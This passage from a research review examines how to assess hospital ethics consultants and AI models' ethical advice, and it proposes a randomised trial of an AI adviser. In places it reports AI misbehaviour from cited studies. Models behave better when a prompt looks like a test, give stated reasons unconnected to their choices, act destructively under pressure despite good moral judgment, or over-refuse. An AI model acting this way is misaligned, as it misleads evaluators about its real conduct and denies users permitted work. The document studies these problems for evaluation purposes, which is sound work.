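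### What disagreement can mean

Consultants may disagree because one of them is incompetent, because they have different facts, or because they weigh values differently. In the dispute over Mrs. Ludford, whose doctors want to stop intensive care against her family's wishes, one consultant might recommend stopping because she mistakenly believes that relatives lose any legal role once the doctors agree. A supervisor should correct that mistake.

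Another consultant might refuse to recommend anything until a neurologist says whether Mrs. Ludford is dying or could return to her earlier condition, but may be willing to once the neurologist's report arrives. Two other consultants might both know the law and the prognosis and still disagree because one gives more weight to the burdens of treatment and the other to the family's account of what Mrs. Ludford valued.

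To distinguish these explanations, researchers could let every consultant read the full chart and ask questions, then see which disagreements remained. They could then check each consultant's reasons against points on which the profession agrees. Kelly Turner, the lead researcher of the references survey, gave Kusterbeck two examples: parents may not refuse treatment that a child needs immediately to survive, and patients who can decide for themselves may refuse life support they find too burdensome. A consultant who contradicts either needs a very good explanation.

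Some disagreements would remain even after this test. Turner mentions a method of organ donation in which surgeons restore blood flow to the organs after the donor's heart has stopped. Leading scholars and hospitals take opposite sides on it. Their disagreement doesn't show incompetence, but a donor's family may get different advice depending on which consultant is on duty. The consultant should at least tell the family that others in the field disagree.

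### From a guidebook to a certificate

In 1998 ASBH published the first edition of its *Core Competencies*, a report on the knowledge and skills that ethics consultation requires. It listed consultants' ethical obligations but opposed certifying individuals, largely because consultants came from so many disciplines. In 2005 the bioethicist Robert Baker argued that the field should "assert its integrity and independence" as a profession.

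By the second edition, in 2011, ASBH had moved some way towards this view. *Updated core competencies for consults are important milestone for bioethics* reports that ASBH now valued expert consultants who were accountable for the quality of their work, though it did not endorse any particular way of checking that quality.

ASBH circulated a draft of the third edition in 2024. ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants* asks every consultation service to meet seven standards:

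- let everyone involved in a case request a consultation
- have a comprehensive written policy
- follow a systematic procedure
- set rules for formal meetings
- notify the relevant people
- document the consultation properly
- keep assessing and improving quality

In the draft, ASBH no longer supports using the full committee for consultations, although 16 percent of active services generally did so in 2018. It says that a hospital without enough expertise should give its consultants access to a certified consultant. It also says that consultants should generally decline to give quick informal opinions about a patient, because the requester may leave out something important.

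ASBH has since published the third edition. In ASBH's *Use Case*, Ruchika Mishra, who directs bioethics at the hospital group Sutter Health, describes how she measures trainees' progress against the new edition. She welcomes its greater focus on what the individual consultant should be able to do. She also notes that fellowships in clinical ethics have no common training standards. Even the few consultants who have completed one may therefore have learned quite different things.

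ASBH also adopted a code of ethics. *A Code of Ethics for Healthcare Ethics Consultants*, by Tarzian and Wocial, describes its history. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Strengthening the Quality of Ethics Consultants and Consultation*, a draft of the code included duties to be competent and to preserve one's integrity. A consultant can cite such a code when a manager wants her to change her advice, but a hospital cannot use a duty of competence to judge whether she is competent.

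An ASBH task force therefore proposed assessing consultants individually, first by portfolio and then, for those who passed, by oral examination. The Hastings Center's *Improving the Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultants* (2013) quotes the task force's warning that doubtful credentials and wide variations in practice "may be placing patients at risk".

Fins, Kodish and colleagues tested the first step on 23 portfolios in *A Pilot Evaluation of Portfolios for Quality Attestation of Clinical Ethics Consultants*. The scores varied widely, so the raters were distinguishing between candidates, but this doesn't show that the high scorers were better consultants in practice. In *Finding the Right Tools for Assessing Quality of Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Magnus thought that deciding who had passed at this early stage was perhaps a mistake. If consultants who failed the portfolio review never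 take the oral examination, nobody can find out whether they would have failed that too.

ASBH then introduced an examination-based certificate, the Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified credential (HEC-C). Bruce, Feudtner and colleagues report in *Developing, Administering, and Scoring the Healthcare Ethics Consultant Certification Examination* that 138 candidates took the first examination in November 2018. Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* explains that the examination's content comes from a 2017 ASBH study of what consultants do. Early in the programme, 209 of 225 applicants earned the certificate. According to *Task Force Aims to Grow HEC-C Program* (2023), the total had reached 779 by June 2023, about 3 percent of the country's 27,000 or more ethics consultants.

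ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes the certificate as endorsing a consultant's "knowledge of key concepts" and "affirming basic competence". This knowledge matters because a consultant who does not know who may speak for an unconscious patient can do serious damage. But a candidate can know that relatives should report what the patient would have wanted and still be unable to get a grieving husband to talk about it.

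*Ethics Training*, a 2026 notice from the Chaplaincy Innovation Lab, goes further and advertises the examination as "improving quality of care and patient outcomes". The four randomised trials of ethics consultation cannot support this claim, because all four appeared before the certificate existed.

A simple comparison of certified and uncertified consultants would not settle it either. The most committed consultants are probably the most likely to apply, so certified consultants might do better even if preparing for the examination taught them nothing. To learn whether the examination predicts performance, researchers could have candidates, including those who fail it, lead a simulated family meeting, and compare their meeting scores with their examination scores. The raters should not know the examination results.

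### Scoring what consultants write

Another approach is to judge consultants by their written reports. Pearlman, Foglia and colleagues (2016), in *Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool*, describe a scoring method that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed. A rater reads the record of a consultation and considers four elements:

| Element | What a rater might look for in the Ludford case |
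|---|---|
| Ethics question | Whether the team may stop intensive care over the family's objection |
| Information about the case | Her prognosis, what she once said about her values, and what each relative wants |
| Ethical analysis | Reasons for and against continuing, and how they apply to her |
| Conclusions or recommendations | Specific steps, such as how to rebuild the family's trust |

The rater then scores the whole record from 1 (poor) to 4 (strong), with 3 or 4 being acceptable. A single overall score lets the rater give one serious gap more weight than several small ones. For instance, a well-argued record that never mentions what the patient wanted should probably fail.

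But raters often disagree about the score. Magnus reports that raters agreed 43 percent of the time on the four-point score and 74 percent of the time on whether a record passed. Two raters who scored at random, using each point equally often, would agree 25 percent of the time on the score and 50 percent of the time on whether the record passed. The raters did clearly better than that, but one rater's verdict is still a weak basis for deciding whether a consultant keeps their job.

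Training helps somewhat. In a six-session online course, 28 ethics consultants scored one or two records per session and discussed them. Their scores moved closer to the experts' scores, and they were better at recognising very good and very bad records than the ones in between. But only a minority reached the target of matching the experts' scores at least 80 percent of the time.

A written record also shows only part of a consultation. A consultant can write a clear, balanced report after bullying a family into agreement, or three hurried lines after handling a painful meeting well. Some consultations leave no record to score. In the national survey, 14 percent of hospitals entered none of their consultations in patients' medical records.

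The method still has a large advantage over counting cases or asking doctors whether they were satisfied, because somebody reads the reasoning. In 2016, Fox planned to use it on 300 records as part of the national study. That would have given a much better picture of consultants' work than asking one person at each hospital, but none of the seven publications in the Greenwall Foundation's *Healthcare Ethics Consultation (HEC) in U.S. Hospitals* is devoted to the scores.

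### Which standards do hospitals meet?

Tarzian and colleagues used the national survey to check practice against the second edition of the *Core Competencies*. They turned its standards into 12 measures and found only three that more than 75 percent of hospitals met. Two concern access to consultation. Nearly all hospitals let anyone involved request one without the attending physician's permission. The third requires at least one person on the service to have advanced skills in ethics consultation, and 79.3 percent of hospitals met it.

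A hospital can meet either of the first two standards by changing a sentence in its policy. Meeting the third takes skill, but the share that meet it is based on hospitals' reports about their own staff. That share is surprisingly high, given that 8 percent of consultants have a fellowship or degree. One skilled person per service would be enough to meet the standard, and experience can replace a degree, but some hospitals may also have overrated their staff.

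Tarzian was measuring compliance with standards she had helped write as chair of the task force for the second edition. This gave her no obvious reason to report low compliance, but it might have made her less likely to ask whether the standards were the right ones.

Some of the standards matter to patients, whatever their effect on the quality of advice. In the 2024 draft, ASBH says consultants should inform patients, families and surrogates about a consultation in all but extremely rare cases. Yet in 2018 only a quarter of services required notifying the patient or surrogate.

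### Whose interests does certification serve?

Critics charge that certification does more for ethics consultants than for patients. A certificate can raise consultants' status, help them ask for higher pay and keep competitors out, even if their advice is no better. ASBH makes the charge easier to believe by telling consultants that the programme will help them "showcase the value you bring", and by recommending the third edition partly because it strengthens the field's professional identity. People with a stake in the programme have also written much of the commentary on it. Bruce and colleagues sat on the commission that runs the examination, and the ethicists who assessed it in *What the HEC-C?* (2020) had taken part in the first round to support efforts to make the field a profession.

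Other critics doubt that the profession can speak for everyone on ethics. They argue that people disagree too deeply about ethics for any society to certify who is good at it, and that the standards mainly reflect what current law and public policy allow. Only about 60 of ASBH's roughly 1,600 members commented on the second edition.

Supporters of certification reply that untrained consultants already put patients at risk. This argument is strongest for basic knowledge. A consultant who doesn't know that a competent patient may refuse surgery is dangerous whatever moral theory is right, and an examination can catch that. The argument is weaker for judgment in hard cases, where the standards themselves often leave several options open. Certification does not have to settle the further dispute over whether anyone can be an expert on what is right.

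Professional standards might also help a consultant resist pressure from her employer, because she can point to written requirements for good practice. They can help her ask for money too. One person Kusterbeck interviewed about children's hospitals suggests showing hospital leaders the unmet standards to argue for more staff.

Making the certificate compulsory now would probably do more harm than good. About 4,050 general hospitals have a consultation service, more than five for every certified consultant in 2023. Small hospitals would have to close their services or buy advice from elsewhere. A more sensible rule would require each service to have someone with proven skill available by phone, who also regularly reads a sample of its reports. This would also give isolated consultants supervision, which 41 percent of them never had.

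### Checking an AI adviser's competence

The hospital sources do not discuss AI, but some of their lessons seem to apply to it. One is to test an adviser model on cases as well as on its knowledge. For example, a daughter might want an agent to message her father, who has dementia, in his dead wife's name. A model that has read the bioethics literature may correctly explain every rule about deceiving people with dementia, yet fail to ask about the father's wishes. A test of this case should include the family's emails and check whether the adviser finds his old request that his children never lie to him.

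Auditors should also read the adviser's reasons. Using the hospital tool's four elements, they could check whether the adviser identified the question, found the relevant facts, weighed the reasons and recommended something the agent could do. An adviser might recommend against the messages only because its rules forbid impersonation. This recommendation may be right, but the same adviser could miss the father's wishes in a case without impersonation.

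Disagreement among raters is less of an obstacle to evaluating AI advisers than to evaluating hospital consultants. A hospital may have three records a year for judging a consultant, while a developer can have raters score 1,000 pieces of advice from the same model. If 80 percent pass, the margin of error from sampling is only about 2.5 percentage points either way, and random differences between raters largely cancel out. But scoring more advice doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share, such as a preference for long answers, and it makes the biased result look more precise.

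Auditors also need to check written reasons against behaviour, because a model can write a good explanation that had little to do with its choice. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that models could improve their answers after writing inaccurate critiques. An auditor could remove the fact the adviser names as decisive and rerun the case. If the adviser cites the father's request as its reason for objecting, but objects just as strongly when the request is missing from the emails, the auditor has reason to doubt its explanation.

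Developers should publish the results, including the cases the adviser failed and how often the raters disagreed. Many hospitals handle too few consultations for such figures to be informative, but a developer whose adviser answers thousands of requests a day has enough cases.

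## How good is the ethical advice of AI models, and how could it be tested?

Nobody has shown that ethical advice from an AI model leads to better decisions. Researchers have measured how consistently models answer short ethical questions and how much readers like their advice, but not whether people fare better when a person or another model follows it.

### Steady answers to short questions

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It put 60 invented medical dilemmas to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Each dilemma ended with a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and each model answered it three times. Newer models have since overtaken all five.

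On average, two models gave the same answer 79.0 percent of the time, but some of that agreement could be due to chance. The five models said yes to about 37 percent of the cases and no to 63 percent, so two models answering at random in those proportions would agree about 53 percent of the time (0.37² + 0.63²). Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here agreement was 26 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 47, which gives a kappa of 0.55.

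In 27 of the 59 cases that all five models answered, at least one model disagreed with the others. Llama-3-8B was the only dissenter in 13 of them, mostly by saying no when the rest said yes. The stronger models therefore agreed more than the overall figure suggests. The researchers also compared the models' explanations in seven cases where all five said no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially.

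The models were also consistent, giving the same answer all three times in 85 percent of cases (DeepSeek-R1) to 100 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B). A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its consistency. Gemini 2.5 Pro typically rated its confidence at 0.95 out of 1 but changed its answer in a tenth of the cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave 0.75 and never changed its answer.

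Consistent answers are not necessarily good ones, since a program that always answered no would also be perfectly consistent. Mitsuyama and colleagues deliberately set no standard of correctness, so they could not tell whether the answers were good. None of the three researchers who wrote and reviewed the cases had formal training in ethics. The typical case was also only 18 words long, too short to include a family's history or a doctor's doubts about the prognosis.

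### Firm advice where doctors are divided

Models are also consistent on longer cases. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 American doctors 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 percent of the doctors chose the same option. The researchers put each case to each model ten times. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 percent of the cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors.

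The models usually discussed values on both sides before choosing an option. A patient who reads such an answer learns that there are arguments for the other option, but not that half the doctors might have recommended it.

Chandak and colleagues also used the choices to estimate what each model values. They labelled every option according to whether it promotes, violates or leaves alone each of four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. For example, holding a psychiatric patient against her will might promote beneficence and nonmaleficence but violate autonomy and justice. Promoting a value counts as +1, leaving it alone as 0 and violating it as −1. For each value, the researchers subtracted the second option's score from the first's to get a difference, D. They then looked for the four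 weights, w, that best predicted the choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ + w₃D₃ + w₄D₄

If a model keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, even when that option is worse in other respects, its weight on autonomy is high. The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100 percent.

The doctors as a group gave autonomy a share of 43.7 percent, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro gave it 6.1 to 12.8 percent. The other eight models differed from the group no more than most individual doctors did.

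These shares depend heavily on the labels. When other doctors relabelled the cases, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two. Ranking the models by their distance from the doctors gave much more stable results. The method therefore seems better at spotting an unusual model than at describing what that model values. It also leaves out much of an ethics consultant's work, because each case states the patient's or family's wishes and gives the model no chance to ask questions, negotiate or suggest a third option.

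### Training the question to fit the answer

*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), a Mayo Clinic study, put 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy to ChatGPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 and compared their answers with the majority view of five doctors. At first the models matched the doctors in only 22 to 27 cases, with kappas from 0 to 0.32. The doctors agreed well with one another (0.77), and the models agreed almost as well among themselves (0.73), so a hospital that consulted all three models might have mistaken a shared error for confirmation.

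The researchers then revised the instructions to the models until they could not reduce the disagreements any further. The models then matched the doctors in 38 to 40 of the 44 cases, with kappas from 0.73 to 0.82. But the researchers used the same 44 cases to tune the instructions and to calculate the final score, and they report no test on new cases, so part of the improvement may not carry over to others.

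One example suggests how the improvement came about. A nine-year-old girl breaks her elbow at school and needs a non-urgent operation. When the researchers asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in her interest. When they reworked the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini answered no, because her parents or guardian had to consent.

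Gemini could evidently apply the rule about consent once the question mentioned it, but someone who knows to ask about consent hardly needs an adviser to raise it. Matching five doctors is also a limited achievement, since they came from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, and even trained ethics consultants often disagree about a case.

### Advice that readers like

Another approach is to let people choose between a model's advice and an expert's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In a 2023 pilot, readers who did not know the source preferred GPT-4's advice to Appiah's in 57 percent of choices. The readers included 11 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They preferred GPT-4 in 55.5 percent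 of choices, but with so few experts, this preference could easily be due to chance.

In the main experiment, with 642 members of the public, people who had seen only the dilemma said they would rather hear from the AI in 27.4 percent of cases. People who read both pieces of advice and knew who had written each favoured GPT-4 in 46.8 percent of choices, while those who read the same texts without the names favoured it in 53.7 percent. The seven-point gap between the last two groups comes from the label alone.

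These results show that readers found a 2023 model's ethical advice about as useful as a well-known philosopher's, but they are weaker evidence that the advice was sound. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate, and they acknowledge that readers judged substance and delivery together. A warm, fluent answer can also persuade readers who won't have to live with the result. Neither the people who wrote to the column nor the spouses, friends and relatives concerned rated the advice.

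Whether people follow advice is no better a sign of its quality than whether they like it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment in which people read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Their judgments shifted toward the advice, whether or not it came with a reason.

### Judging the reasons as well as the answer

Some philosophers think researchers should stop looking for correct answers to most moral questions. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence published between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-two of them compared the models' answers with a reference, such as the views of paid online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and that different ways of combining their opinions produce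 different "correct" answers.

They would instead ask whether a model is reasonable, as people ask about each other. The table gives their four criteria. The examples are new and use the Ludford dispute over life support.

| A reasonable adviser | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Gives answers within an acceptable range | It tells the doctors to deceive the family |
| Supports them with adequate reasons | It recommends stopping treatment but never discusses what Mrs. Ludford valued |
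| Treats morally similar cases alike | It gives the family's wishes more weight when the family threatens to sue |
| Makes understandable mistakes | It invents an advance directive, when a reasonable mistake would be to misread an ambiguous one |

Somebody still has to decide what counts as acceptable, so people with different values will still disagree about borderline cases. But people who cannot agree on whether Mrs. Ludford's treatment should continue can probably agree that nobody should lie to her family. Consistency is not enough without the other criteria, because a model that always gave patients' wishes too little weight would still treat similar cases alike.

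None of the 69 studies checked whether a model's stated reasons had produced its verdict, and only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Almost all used tidy cases that had already been sorted, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99 percent of the work for the model.

*Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) tries to grade the reasoning itself on analytic quality, breadth, depth, consistency and decisiveness. The seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, generally reached the same decisions but differed in how rigorously they explained them. Decisiveness is an awkward criterion for an ethics adviser, because the best response to a case may be to wait for more information, such as the neurologist's report in the Ludford case.

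The strongest evidence in the models' favour also concerns reasons. MoReBench pairs moral dilemmas with philosophers' checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, note that models score poorly when a program marks their free-form answers against these checklists. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68 to 72 percent. Zhu and Lazar then asked the models to write checklists themselves, as the philosophers had. The models' checklists captured 84 to 89 percent of the content of the philosophers' checklists.

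Models can therefore identify more of the considerations in a dilemma than their ordinary answers include, and a developer might get better advice by having the adviser list the considerations before making a recommendation. But the checklist test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored only 54 percent with free-form answers but 86 percent on the checklist test, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models may be able to identify most of the considerations. A long list can also include the decisive point without giving it special weight, and Zhu and Lazar accept that organising the points into a sound argument is a separate skill.

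### When a test looks like a test

A model may also do better on a moral question that resembles its safety training. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call this performative compliance. They asked 14 models to choose between two options in 100 everyday dilemmas, first without giving the race or gender of the person concerned. They then either described the person directly, for instance as a Hispanic woman, or included a logic puzzle from which the model had to work out the same facts.

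Models that had first chosen the better option for that person switched to the worse one in about 10 percent of cases with the direct description and about 15 percent with the puzzle, a rise of 4.4 percentage points. Switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models nearly always solved the puzzle, so they had not simply missed who the person was.

The models varied widely around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed modestly, some small models changed a great deal, and GPT-4o became slightly fairer with the puzzle. A further experiment suggested that most of the effect in the small models came simply from the effort of solving a puzzle. The researchers do not know how far the result applies to real conversations, where a name or a dialect may reveal who someone is.

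This test measured fairness, not advice, but it gives developers a reason to hide the purpose of their tests. An adviser that behaves well when a prompt is labelled as an ethical dilemma may do worse when the same problem is part of a request to tidy up someone's calendar.

Irrelevant material can affect models too. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes several cases in which morally irrelevant context led models to behave immorally. Kilov and colleagues found much more stability, but they measured which features models listed, and a model can list the same features and still weigh them differently.

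### From advice to action

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on agents, concludes that models that score well on tests of moral judgment can still act destructively when they face conflicting goals or social pressure. An agent could therefore agree with an adviser's excellent advice and still not follow it.

A short search of the research literature found no study that measured whether a model changed its actions after another model gave it ethical advice it was free to reject. Such a study may exist. The closest ones found differ from this design in important ways.

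Some systems change an agent's actions by giving it a score instead of advice, so the agent has no reasons to consider or reject. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), a language model scores how immoral each possible move in a text game is, and the score steers the agent playing the game. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) reports that a similar "artificial conscience" led a game-playing agent to commit fewer unethical acts but also to win fewer points.

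Reviewer models have produced larger effects. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) describes a reviewer that raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals of harmful tasks from 52.6 to 99.4 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 72 to 100 percent. Those figures cover only harmful requests, so a program that refused everything would also score 100 percent. They also do not measure what happens when an agent is allowed to consider the reviewer's objection and proceed anyway.

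Other studies involve real persuasion but measure only models' stated choices. In *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024), one model tries to persuade another to change its first choice in 1,367 moral scenarios. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) has models debate who was at fault in 1,000 everyday conflicts. Some models revised their verdicts far more readily than others.

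*Under the Influence* (2026) studies how AI agents act when another model advises them, but the advice is not about ethics. The adviser sends suggestions to an agent that is navigating websites, merging code or shopping. The researchers tell some advisers to help and others to mislead. They know the best choice in each task, which they would not know in most ethical dilemmas.

### A trial of an AI adviser

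A developer could fill this gap with a randomised trial. The design below is a proposal that combines parts of the studies above with lessons from the hospital trials. Chance would assign each task to one of three groups:

- **No adviser.** The acting model does the task as usual.
- **Adviser.** A second model reads the same material and gives its advice, which the acting model may reject.
- **Second thoughts.** The acting model gets no advice, but the program asks it to reconsider whether it has overlooked anyone's wishes or interests.

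The third group matters because any pause to reconsider might help, just as Bai and colleagues' large models improved their answers even without a written critique. If reconsidering alone works as well as an adviser, the developer does not need the adviser. For a fair comparison, the acting model in the third group should get about as much extra time to reason as the adviser uses in the second.

*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) describes a suitable way to connect the two models, though for general problem-solving. The adviser cannot use tools, take actions or submit the final answer. The program adds the adviser's advice to the acting model's next instruction and changes nothing else. Researchers can then record separately whether the acting model received advice and whether it followed that advice. The main comparison should include every task in each group, even those where the acting model did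 not follow the advice, because a developer needs to know what the adviser achieves in practice.

The tasks should look like ordinary work. In the task about messages to the father with dementia, the agent would get his daughter's request and several months of family emails, and nothing would mention ethics. Many other tasks should be harmless, so that the trial would also reveal whether an adviser objects to everything.

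Researchers could borrow some tasks from existing tests. *ABHBench* (2026) has models make moral choices as they play a video game, without giving them any moral rules. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), none of nine models consistently behaved morally in games where ethics conflicted with rewards. Games are convenient because researchers can rerun them, but they affect no real people whom researchers could ask for an opinion.

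*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) offers a precedent with human decision-makers. People chose between a selfish and a generous option after reading advice from a person, advice from GPT-4, or no advice. The human advisers earned an extra £2 if a reader followed their advice. A trial of ethical advice should avoid such rewards, because an adviser rewarded this way learns to be persuasive whether or not it is right.

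### Who decides what went wrong?

People who don't know which group each task came from would then rate what the acting model did, so the researchers would have to remove every trace of the adviser from the record. Before the trial, the researchers should define a bad decision. The definition would include overlooking wishes, inventing facts, leaving people out of consideration and refusing a reasonable request.

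The raters should include people like those affected. For the father's case, that means people with early dementia as well as carers, and perhaps an ethics consultant. A panel of only AI agent users might share the daughter's point of view. If most carers accept the messages and most people with dementia reject them, the researchers should report both results, because an average would hide the disagreement that made the decision hard.

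### How many tasks would it take?

Suppose the acting model makes a bad decision in 10 percent of tasks, and the developer wants to know whether an adviser reduces this to 7 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference when there is none. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. The number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

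n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of bad decisions. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent risk, and 0.84 to the 80 percent power. With rates of 0.10 and 0.07, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1551 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,350 tasks per group.

The size of the difference has a large effect on this number:

| Rates of bad decisions to tell apart | Tasks per group |
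|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 10% and 7% | 1,350 |
| 8% and 7% | 10,900 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 |

Few hospitals could run even the 1,350-task version. The San Diego service, with about 115 consultations a year, would need more than 23 years to see the 2,700 cases required for two groups. Schneiderman's larger trial needed seven hospitals to enroll 551 patients, and a trial of that size has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 7 percent.

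An AI developer can run 4,050 tasks, enough for all three groups, quickly and at little cost. The human ratings would take longer. If three people rate each task and each spends ten minutes on it, the ratings would take about 2,000 hours in total, roughly a year's work for one person. A large developer could afford this, and many raters could share the work.

The row for 8 and 7 percent covers the case where second thoughts alone reduce bad decisions from 10 to 8 percent and an adviser reduces them to 7. A trial with 1,350 tasks per group would probably show that the adviser is better than doing nothing, but it would be far too small to show that the adviser is better than second thoughts. A developer who wants to justify the adviser should design the trial for the second comparison.

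Mistakes by raters also raise the number of tasks the trial needs. If raters miss a fifth of the bad decisions and wrongly mark 5 percent of the good ones as bad, true rates of 10 and 7 percent will look like 12.5 and 10.25 percent. Because the difference is smaller, the trial needs about 3,100 tasks per group. Training the raters carefully may therefore save more work than it takes.

The tasks must also differ from one another. A developer could easily produce 1,350 versions of the father's case by changing names and details, but testing on them would mostly show how the adviser handles one kind of deception.

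In simulated tasks, the developer can save effort by running each task both with and without the adviser. If the adviser corrects the decision in 4 percent of tasks and spoils it in 1 percent, about 430 tasks are enough to detect the improvement. The number would be higher if the acting model's decisions often differ between identical runs. Real requests can't be repeated this way, because once the father has received the first message, nobody can find out how he would have felt without it.

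## Is advice better from one adviser or from a group?

Small teams usually handle consultations in 65.1 percent of active US ethics consultation services, but nobody has shown that teams advise better than individuals or full committees. None of the four randomised trials of ethics consultation compared these three approaches.

Between 2000 and 2018, the share of services that generally use an individual consultant rose from 9 to 18.6 percent, while the share that use a full committee fell from 23 to 16.3 percent. Fox and colleagues link the growth of individual consultation to workload, since slightly fewer people now handle almost twice as many cases. Small hospitals still rely more on full committees, which handle 27 percent of cases in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds and 8.5 percent in hospitals with 500 beds or more. This may be sensible, because a hospital with one case a year may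 need several people to supply the knowledge that a single trained consultant has elsewhere.

### Speed, range and responsibility

*Ethics Consultation*, a guide by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues for the hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, recommends individual consultants only for the most straightforward cases, and only if the consultant is highly skilled. An individual has nobody at hand to notice a personal bias. The guide suggests a full committee for cases that might set a precedent or end up in court. A small team can save time by dividing the work, for instance by sending one member to the bedside to report back, but the others then depend on what that member noticed.

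The guide advises every service to use all three forms and to choose between them case by case. In the later national survey, only 20.5 percent of active services had used all three, and 40.8 percent had used the same form for every case.

Some consultants think a second person is rarely necessary. In *Unexpected issues hinder ethics committees effectiveness*, the ethicist Pauley recalls handling 90 percent of a medical centre's consultations and finding that only a few needed more than one ethicist. This is weak evidence, because a consultant who overlooks something usually doesn't know it. Pauley also had so many cases that colleagues could not discuss them all afterwards. In *Ethics Committees and Consultation*, Pearlman considers reviewing cases afterwards essential, whichever form of consultation a hospital uses. He adds that doctors and nurses who can always call an expert may never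 learn to handle ethical problems themselves.

An individual is also easier to hold responsible. If a consultant gives Mrs. Ludford's family bad advice, they know whose reasoning to question. The judges in the Quinlan case liked committees partly because a committee spreads responsibility, but the Veterans Affairs guide treats this as a danger. When everyone shares responsibility, members may become complacent and slip into groupthink, agreeing without examining their reasons because nobody wants to upset the others.

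It is unclear how often groupthink occurs in ethics committees. The closest evidence comes from ordinary medical teams. *Medical residents' perceptions of group biases in medical decision making* reports interviews with 16 doctors in training, nearly all of whom could recall a case of groupthink. In every case, they had gone along with the senior doctor. An ethics committee that includes senior doctors could easily have the same problem. *Evaluating the effectiveness of clinical ethics committees* warns that a committee may reach consensus because one member dominates or because its members never held different views.

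### Groups of models accept more direct harm

A group of AI models can reach a different moral judgment from the one its members reach alone. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, standard dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Working alone, each model rated how acceptable the harmful act was from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work towards a shared judgment and give a rating in each round. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

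The groups gave higher ratings than lone models, meaning they were more willing to accept harm for the greater good. The overall difference was 0.31 in log-odds, so the odds of a rating above any chosen point on the scale were about 1.36 times as high in groups (e^0.31). If half of the ratings by lone models were above 4, about 58 percent of the group ratings would be.

The effect came from personal dilemmas, in which someone directly harms another person. The coefficient for these dilemmas was 0.59, which would raise the share from 50 to 64 percent. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as whether to flip a switch that diverts the danger towards one person. Groups of three shifted no more than pairs. All six models' ratings shifted in the same direction, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

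Philosophers disagree about whether it is right to sacrifice one person for five, so the shift is not necessarily a mistake. But a developer who tests one copy of an adviser and then deploys three copies as a panel may get advice that nobody has tested. The groups deliberated for six rounds, while a lone model reflected and answered, so some of the shift may come from longer deliberation and not from the presence of other models.

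Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently for a different reason. According to research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, people in groups pay more attention to consequences, while their respect for moral rules and their reluctance to act at all stay the same. Among the AI models, groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when doing so produced the best result. Groups of Llama 3.3 also became more favourable to some choices with the worst overall results, which greater attention to consequences cannot explain.

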